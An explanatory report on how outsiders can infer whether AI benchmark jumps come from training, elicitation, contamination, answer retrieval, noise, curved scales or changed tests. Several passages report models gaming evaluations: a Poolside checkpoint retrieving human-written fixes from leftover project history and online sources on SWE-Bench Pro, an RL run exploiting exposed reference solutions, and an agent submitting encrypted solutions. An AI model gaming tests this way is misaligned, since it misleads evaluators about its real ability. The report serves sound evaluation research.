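# Inferring Undisclosed Training or Elicitation Changes from Benchmark Trends

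## What does an outsider know when a benchmark score jumps?

Researchers compare AI models and track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores tend to rise from one model to the next, and a score jump is a rise larger than earlier results would suggest. Developers sometimes explain a jump, but often they publish little beyond the new score, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the scores. It may be a training change, meaning any change to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It may instead be an elicitation change, in which the developer uses the same weights differently, for example with a better prompt or more attempts per question. The model may also have had access to the answers, or the measurement may have gone wrong.

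In May 2026 Poolside, a company that builds coding models, described a benchmark jump whose cause it had found. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. They do not specify whether the 20% is in percentage points or relative to the old score, so the run started from either about 44% or about 53%. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can repair real software by giving it a project as it stood before a known fix and asking for the fix. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

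The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They read the model's attempts and found that the test's copy of each project included its later history, which contained the fix human programmers had written. The model was searching that history and finding the fix. The team deleted the later history, and on further review they also found attempts to look up the same fixes online, on the code-hosting site GitHub and in package registries and web archives. This is answer retrieval, which means finding a known solution during the test instead of working it out.

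It is harder to tell how much of the jump came from retrieval. Adams and colleagues give no score on the repaired test for the checkpoint that jumped (a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training). According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the released Laguna M.1 averaged 49.2% on the repaired version over four runs, and Poolside found no significant cheating when it reviewed them. But that is a different checkpoint, so the gap of roughly 15 points only hints at the size of the effect.

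Poolside could establish the cause because it had logs of each step the model took on each task. *Maco-RL* (2026), whose team also had such logs, reports that in one early training run the model exploited exposed reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

If Poolside had published only the 64%, an outsider would have had that score, its place on a leaderboard and perhaps some flat scores on other benchmarks. They could have known that retrieval was possible, since someone had publicly reported the leftover history in SWE-Bench Pro the year before. But they could not have known whether it had happened, because flat scores elsewhere fit both retrieval and a training run that concentrated on this kind of task.

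A gain on SWE-Bench Pro can come from an ordinary cause, such as more training, or from retrieval, and the score alone doesn't show which. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, report a score 11% higher than their previous model's after far more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the same pretrained model. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, attributes 63% of one released model's successes on the same benchmark to retrieval. That model was Opus 4.8 Max.

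### The chain behind a score

A score is the end product of a chain of choices and accidents, and a change anywhere along the chain can move it.

The chain starts with training data, which developers use to produce the model's weights. They usually pretrain a model on a very large body of text and code, then fine-tune it on selected examples, then apply reinforcement learning. Some training data is directly relevant to the test. Contamination means that the training data includes the benchmark's own items or answers. Training on the test task means using the same kind of material without the actual items, such as thousands of software repairs that are not in SWE-Bench Pro.

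After training, a model's score still depends on how someone runs it, including the prompt, which is the text that instructs the model, and sampling settings such as temperature, which control how random its output is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found four different prompts. When it varied the prompt and temperature for a single model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions in the test, that spread was not statistically significant.

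Larger effects come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory during a task (often called a harness). A model that works through a task inside a scaffold, one action after another, is called an agent. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

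Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) compares the same model with its thinking mode off and on. Turning it on raised the score from 60.4% to 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 16.5% to 40.4% on DeepSWE, both tests of long coding tasks. On DeepSWE, the average output per attempt grew from about 99,000 tokens to about 249,000. If the scores were unlabeled, a reader could easily attribute the DeepSWE gain to a new generation of model.

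Another factor is the test environment, meaning the machine, files and network connection that the model has to work with. This includes Poolside's leftover project history, as well as limits on time and memory. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, its maintainers recalibrated those limits, repaired some tasks and removed others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 therefore come from different tests, despite the shared name.

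The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that every model's score varied by host. In one case, a service did not receive the reasoning effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

Finally, a scoring rule turns the model's output into a score. The rule may check for an exact answer, run software tests, or use a second model as grader. Chance affects every stage, so Poolside ran each coding benchmark four times for its technical report and published the mean.

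An unexplained jump may come from any of these links, and what it implies about the model depends on which.

| Explanation | What happened | What it would mean for real ability |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training change | New pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Ability rose, and other tests of the same skills should show it |
| Training on the test task | Practice on similar material, without the actual items | Ability rose on this kind of task; elsewhere the gain may be small |
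| Contamination | Test items or answers in the training data | Little or no gain on new problems |
| Elicitation change | Better prompt or scaffold, more attempts, more inference compute | Same weights; users gain if they adopt the same setup and pay its cost |
| Answer retrieval | The model found known solutions during the test | Skill at searching, with little evidence of skill at solving |
| Gaming the scoring rule | The output satisfied the grader without doing the task | No gain in the skill under test |
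| Changed or faulty measurement | Different tasks, limits, grader or hosting | None; an earlier score may have been too low, or the new one too high |
| Chance | A lucky run | None |

Several rows can apply at once. A developer that releases a new model has often retrained it, rewritten the scaffold and raised the token limit in the same month.

### Why one number cannot separate the causes

The chain can be written as a rough equation:

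score = f(weights, prompt, scaffold, inference compute, environment, scoring rule) + chance

Training data is not listed separately because it acts through the weights. An outsider who sees two scores has one difference to explain and at least six terms that might account for it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A cause is identified if enough data of the kind available would single it out. More data of the same kind does not help here. A developer could repeat its run a hundred times and shrink the chance term almost to nothing, but the other terms would be no easier to separate.

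An evaluator can estimate how much each change contributed to a jump by varying one factor while holding the others fixed. In a hypothetical case, an old model scored 50% in an old scaffold, and its successor scores 65% in a new one. The 15-point gain could come from training, the scaffold or any mixture of the two. The evaluator runs the two missing combinations and gets 61% for the old model in the new scaffold and 58% for the new model in the old scaffold. The new scaffold therefore adds 11 points to the old model's score but only 7 to the new model's, while the new weights add 8 points in the old scaffold and 4 in the new. Training accounts for between 4 and 8 of the 15 points, depending on which change is counted first.

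Even a complete experiment can still leave a range, because the two effects overlap. Such overlap is probably common, since Epoch AI observes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, as in the example.

The same logic applies to explanations other than scaffolds. To check for contamination, an evaluator keeps the weights and setup the same but uses a held-out test, whose questions the developer could not have used in training. To check for retrieval, the evaluator keeps the weights and questions the same but blocks the model's access to the answers. Poolside did this when it repaired the test environment.

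### What developers disclose and withhold

The number of unknown terms depends first on what the developer publishes about the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 publicly reported results and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting was missing, most often the token limit or the temperature. Results on agentic benchmarks, where the setup matters most, always lacked details of the evaluation's plan and limits.

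They also found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outsiders' entries filled in 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries 0.0%. These figures cover only what was entered in the database, and some of the missing settings may well be in technical reports it did not capture. Poolside's report on Laguna M.1, for example, gives the scaffold, temperature, step limit, context length and the memory available to each task.

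Companies disclose even less about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not fully comparable because the index changed its criteria and its list of companies, but most companies in both editions did lose points. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which an outsider would need to know to confirm or rule out contamination.

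The word "model" has become less definite. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces how OpenAI's documentation moved from research papers towards product pages and safety documents. It describes GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer. A change in the router could alter a benchmark score even if both models' weights stayed the same.

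Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. This suggests that developers report their scores accurately, at least on a simple question-and-answer test. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the scores, because a contaminated model would score just as well when an independent evaluator asked it the same questions.

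### Three levels of access

What an outsider can find out about the cause depends mostly on what they can get their hands on.

Outsiders who have only published scores can check whether the developer changed its settings between releases, whether related benchmarks rose too, and whether the model also moved on a capability index (one number per model, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks). They cannot change any of the steps that produce a score to test their effects, and some causes cannot be detected from scores. For example, Terminal-Bench, which relies partly on its community to spot cheating after the fact, removed an entry from its leaderboard because the submitted agent program contained encrypted solutions.

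Black-box access means access to a model's outputs but not its weights, training data or internal settings. It usually comes through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. An outsider with this access can experiment by changing the prompt, the scaffold, the token budget or the questions. If Poolside's checkpoint had been available this way, an outsider could have run it with and without the project history and compared the scores. They would also have had logs of the actions in their own runs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it provides evidence about the actual system.

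The weak point is that an outsider can only assume the weights stay fixed while the evaluator varies everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists cases where this assumption fails, including mid-evaluation model updates and providers that substitute compressed or weaker models under heavy load without telling anyone.

Outsiders with the fullest access have the model's weights or the developer's logs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes white-box access, to a model's inner workings such as its weights, from outside-the-box access, to data, code, documentation and internal evaluation findings. With the weights, an evaluator can rerun any test and be sure the model hasn't changed, while the logs show what happened in the run that produced the published score. Neither reveals what was in the training data. NVIDIA's page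 for Laguna XS 2.1, a smaller Poolside model, lists the specific training datasets as "Undisclosed".

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access for outside evaluators, and reserves detailed breakdowns of the training data and full internal transcripts for the highest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes current outside access as often no more than black-box, and dependent on the developer's discretion. A developer can choose to share more. When Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026, two months after its account of the weekend jump, it published the full record of every attempt behind every score it reported for the model. Outsiders can now look for retrieval in those runs, much as Poolside's team did in May.

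## Is the jump more than noise, a curved scale or a changed test?

Chance, the arithmetic of percentages or a repair to the test can produce a score jump that has little to do with the model. An outsider can often check for these with little more than published numbers, and it makes sense to do so before looking for a new training method.

### How far chance can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. A model's score on the sample is then an estimate of its score on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of n questions right, the formula is:

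standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an old model scores 70% on a 500-question test and its successor scores 74%. Their standard errors are about 2.0 points each. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the errors combine to √(2.05² + 1.96²), or about 2.8 points, so the 4-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually require a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time.

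But this calculation doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall together. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by comparing the models question by question. Suppose they disagree on only 60 of the 500 questions, with the new model right on 40 of those and the old one on 20. The gap is still 20 questions, or 4 points. The other 440 questions don't affect the gap, so only these 60 can add noise. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 would be a coin flip, and the gap would typically be about √60, or 7.7 questions. The actual gap is about 2.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

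A paired comparison requires the result on each question, which a published total does not contain. Poolside released the full record of attempts for Laguna S 2.1, which is enough to make one.

Some jumps are too large to be explained by sampling noise. Poolside's score on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose over a weekend from at most 53% to about 64%. Even if the two runs are treated as independent samples, those scores are more than four standard errors apart.

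On smaller tests, it is harder to tell a real jump from noise. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of them (31%), "a substantial jump" over the previous high of 19%, set by Gemini 3 Pro. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, they are only about 1.4 standard errors apart.

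According to Epoch, models had solved 13 of the problems before this run, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13. It therefore missed at most two of the nine that Gemini 3 Pro had solved. This means the problems that only one of the two models solved split between 6 to 0 and 8 to 2 in favour of GPT-5.2 Pro. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 0 would occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was probably better, but this run is fairly weak evidence for it.

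The basic formula also assumes the questions are independent, but they often come in clusters. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this, DROP's standard error tripled. For MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages, it nearly doubled. SWE-Bench Pro may have a similar problem, since its tasks come from the histories of a limited set of software projects.

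*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the paired example were 50% too small, the 2.6 would fall to 1.3.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems. Together they solved eight different problems, so only four were solved in both. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the variation due to which questions were chosen for the test.

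Miller calculates how much it helps to collect repeated answers on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. With one answer per question, two models must differ by at least 13.2 points for a paired test to detect the gap 80% of the time. With ten answers per question, 7.5 points is enough. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, even if the answers don't vary at all between runs. These figures rest on invented but reasonable assumptions about how difficulty varies and how closely the models' scores correlate.

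### Reporting the best of many runs

The calculations so far don't account for selective reporting. A developer may test many checkpoints and settings and publish only the best score, which will tend to be too high even if every run was conducted honestly.

This bias grows with how much scores vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does, and two-thirds of the variance in the score comes from the model's answers. On 500 questions, that gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between runs. The best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. So a developer that tests 20 equally good checkpoints once each and reports the highest score will overstate the model's performance by about 3.4 points on average. This would account for most of the gap between 70% and 74% with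 no improvement in the model.

A developer can remove most of this bias by rerunning the winning checkpoint and reporting only the new result. An outsider with API access can do the same for a released model. Some bias may remain because the checkpoint may happen to suit these questions, which only testing it on new questions would reveal.

An outsider who checks 40 pairs of scores for surprising changes is also selecting results, and should expect about two pairs to pass the 5% threshold by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions, 15 pairs in all. It concludes that a claim about which of two models ranks higher needs both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

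### A steady gain on a curved scale

A real gain can look sudden because percentages have a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI models a benchmark score as an S-curve. Very weak models all score near the floor and very strong ones near the ceiling, so the score responds to ability mainly in between. A common choice for such a curve is the logistic function:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Here a is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. If a rises from −2 to 2 in steps of 1, the scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The first step adds 15 points, each of the next two adds 23, and the last adds 15. Someone watching only the percentages would see progress speed up and then slow down, although ability rose by the same amount each time.

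An outsider can undo the curve by converting each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which recovers a. If a jump is no larger than earlier steps on that scale, the curve is enough to explain its size.

The correction matters most near the floor and ceiling. A small gain in ability adds about five times as many points at a score of 50% as at 5%, but the number of points it adds varies by only about a third between 25% and 75%. The curve can therefore explain why a benchmark that sat near zero for a year began to move, but it explains little of a jump like Poolside's, which was in the middle of the scale.

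The steepness of the curve also differs between benchmarks, and Epoch's model gives each one its own slope. The same gain in ability can therefore look like a jump on one test and barely register on another. (Capability indices rest on this model.)

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described a related effect, in which small models performed at about chance level on some tasks and larger models suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness often came from the choice of metric.

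Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only if every part of an answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer will be right 11% of the time. If the rate for each part rises to 90%, the whole answer will be right 35% of the time, and at 95% it will be right 60% of the time. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a partial-credit metric, the sharp rise became a smooth one.

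In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues disputed that the choice of metric explains every sudden rise. They compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under continuous metrics. So the metric seems to explain some sudden rises but not all. A rise that depends on the metric can still matter in practice, because someone who needs all ten parts of an answer right gets much more use from a model that is 95% accurate on each part than from one that is 80% accurate.

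### When the test itself changes

Two scores are also comparable only if they come from the same test. Benchmarks contain mistakes, and fixing them can greatly change the scores of models that haven't changed.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, leaving 338.

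A faulty problem can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so repairs would tend to raise scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's statements, reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar.

The rise was large for some models. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists it at 32% on the corrected version. Noise or a different reasoning setting may explain some of the difference, but a reader who took the two figures from different charts would see a 15-point jump, larger than the "substantial jump" to GPT-5.2 Pro.

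Smaller breaks had come before that. In November 2025, according to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token budget tenfold, then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it fixed one grader and one problem statement and adjusted several models' scores. With 48 problems, each is worth about two percentage points.

When a benchmark changes, the safest remedy is to rerun old models on the new version. If nobody has done that, an outsider should compare scores only within a version.

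A correction to the analysis can have the same effect even if the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It fits an S-curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure contained a penalty that made every curve too shallow, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This tended to make the estimated horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The mistake had therefore made progress look somewhat faster than the data implied.

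The 20% shift is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But it moved the newest results mostly one way, so averaging over more models would not have removed it.

The choice of tasks can matter more. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

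METR also tried counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. An outsider who saw only the horizons would think the model had become worse.

SWE-Bench Pro has a different problem, because many of its faults have not been repaired. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but in July 2026 it published an audit of the public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates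 that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed.

Some of the faults make scores too low, because tests can require details that the instructions never mention, or the instructions can suggest the wrong behaviour. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text starting with one space, while the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other faults make scores too high, because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Fixing the benchmark could therefore raise or lower a given model's score.

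OpenAI also reports that the best scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The model that reached 80.3% must therefore have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, or a third of them. Weak tests would account for some of these passes, and a model might guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. A model could also pass broken tasks if it had seen the original fix in training or looked it up during the test.

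## Does a break in the trend reveal a change in training?

A jump on one benchmark may come from a quirk of that benchmark. If models begin to improve faster across dozens of benchmarks, a change in how developers train them becomes a more plausible explanation. But to see such a break, an outsider needs a measure of progress that lasts for years. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because the best models soon score near the top.

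### One scale for models and benchmarks

A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula that links them is the S-curve from the previous section, with its own position and steepness for each benchmark:

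score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper therefore fixes one test, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, they would score about 33% and 88%. If its difficulty were 0, both would score above 99%, so the benchmark could not distinguish them. Frontier capability, meaning the capability of the best model available at each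 date, has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The formula also predicts each model's score on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for work with images. Comparing predicted and actual scores would probably also have flagged Poolside's checkpoint, whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped while its other scores stayed flat.

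A capability index cannot separate the effects of training from those of elicitation. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Where a model has scores under several settings, the paper takes the highest. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can therefore raise a model's measured capability, just as a change in training can.

### How soon would a break show?

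Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated models whose capability rises steadily until a chosen date and then rises faster, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then fitted a line with one bend, estimated the date of the bend from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor.

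This method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. In data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently sped up, and the method never misses a real speed-up. An alarm then raises that chance to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

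Even these results may be optimistic, because the simulated data contained exactly one sharp bend, which is the shape the method looks for. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and may need other methods.

When the researchers ran the method on real scores, it placed a bend in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The ratio, 1.95, was just below their threshold of 2.

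### Eight curves and four measures of progress

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line because it has more free parameters, so predicting later data is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models' results.

Their measures were:

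- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which they built from question-by-question results on several tests, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no external tools.

The curves ran from steady progress to a runaway:

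| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Constant, with a change at one date if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage |
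| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A reasoning model is one that writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before it answers.

The researchers compared the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to at least four or five early data points and measured its prediction error on later models. Then they added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. They also checked whether deleting single observations changed which curve predicted best. They prepared four versions of the data, including one with only models that set a record on release and another with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

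None of this changed the main conclusions. The index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a straight line predicted best.

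### What the date of a break leaves open

Ho and colleagues found a bend in the trend in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until September. Taken at face value, that would mean reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

But the early date may be a product of the method. If, as Epoch's later study suggests, the trend jumped suddenly and then became steeper, a fit whose two lines must meet can reach the higher level only by starting the steeper line too early. The error equals the size of the jump divided by the difference between the slopes. With slopes of 0.35 and 0.69 units a year, a jump of 0.14 units would move the apparent bend from September back to April. A jump of that size is plausible, since it equals the gap between o3 and GPT-5 on the paper's scale.

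Knowing exactly when a break occurred would not identify its cause. Epoch points out that three changes arrived over the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out reasoning tokens, and developers scaled up inference compute. More reinforcement learning is a training change, while extra inference compute can be a pure elicitation change. Reasoning tokens involve both, because a model learns to produce them in training and then uses compute to generate them with every answer. For example, switching on the thinking mode of Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 doesn't change the weights, but training had presumably prepared the model to use it.

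The shape of a break in the trend is only weak evidence of a change in training. If a developer raises its token budget once, its later scores will be higher but won't climb faster. A lasting change in slope requires something that keeps growing from one model to the next. That could be reinforcement learning, but it could also be inference compute if developers raise it with every release. An evaluator has to run the same weights with different inference budgets to tell the two apart.

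### How the starting date changes METR's trend

The estimated pace of progress also depends heavily on the start date. Using Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded set of tasks, METR (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since the series began in 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. All three estimates predate METR's correction of March 2026.

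The longest series also mixes two sets of tasks. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it carried over their old estimates. A later starting date avoids this problem but leaves fewer models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had only six data points when it first suggested a faster pace for 2024, with one doubling every three to five months. Choosing a start date after looking at the chart risks the same bias as reporting the best of many runs. In this case, later models kept up the faster pace, so the apparent speedup was probably not a fluke.

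Errors in the human working times matter less for the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for human attempts that failed and for tasks that few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time.

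The scale can also create or hide a break. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. A model that improves at a steady rate will therefore move through that range quickly, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

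Frontier models passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in that period may come from the scale. METR's January table gives the two models horizons of 3.5 and 60 minutes, or about one doubling every 5.6 months. Growth then sped up to about one doubling every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 320 minutes nine months later. If the scale explained all of the acceleration, growth should have slowed once models reached longer tasks. These rates compare single, uncertain estimates, but Fithian's correction seems to make the later acceleration look stronger.

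### Where the gains appear

The kinds of task on which progress accelerates can help narrow down the cause. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check an answer, because training requires rewards for a very large number of attempts. If reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, mathematics and coding should show larger gains than work that is hard to score. Better pretraining on general text would more likely improve performance across many kinds of task.

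The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, as this account predicts. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. But it had no comparable long-running measure outside those fields, so it could not have detected a speed-up there. Long chains of reasoning probably also help most with mathematics and code, so a larger token budget could produce much the same pattern as targeted training.

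WeirdML V2 only partly supplies the missing comparison. Its tasks are also automatically scored coding tasks, so progress on it should have sped up if progress on all checkable tasks had. Epoch suggests a narrower explanation, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on writing code in five attempts without tools, so gains made elsewhere may not have carried over. That would be a sign of targeted training, in which developers improved a particular way of working more than programming in general.

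The evidence for this is thin, and a real acceleration on WeirdML V2 could have gone unnoticed. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes the earlier slope uncertain and a change of slope hard to detect. Its cross-validation also began in January 2025, after the supposed break, while the first training windows for the other measures ended in January, June and September 2024.

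Ho and colleagues looked for a different sign of targeting by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers publicise with estimates from benchmarks that they don't. Estimates from the publicised set were only 0.12 units higher, a little under three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large general bias towards publicised benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether developers target whole fields such as coding.

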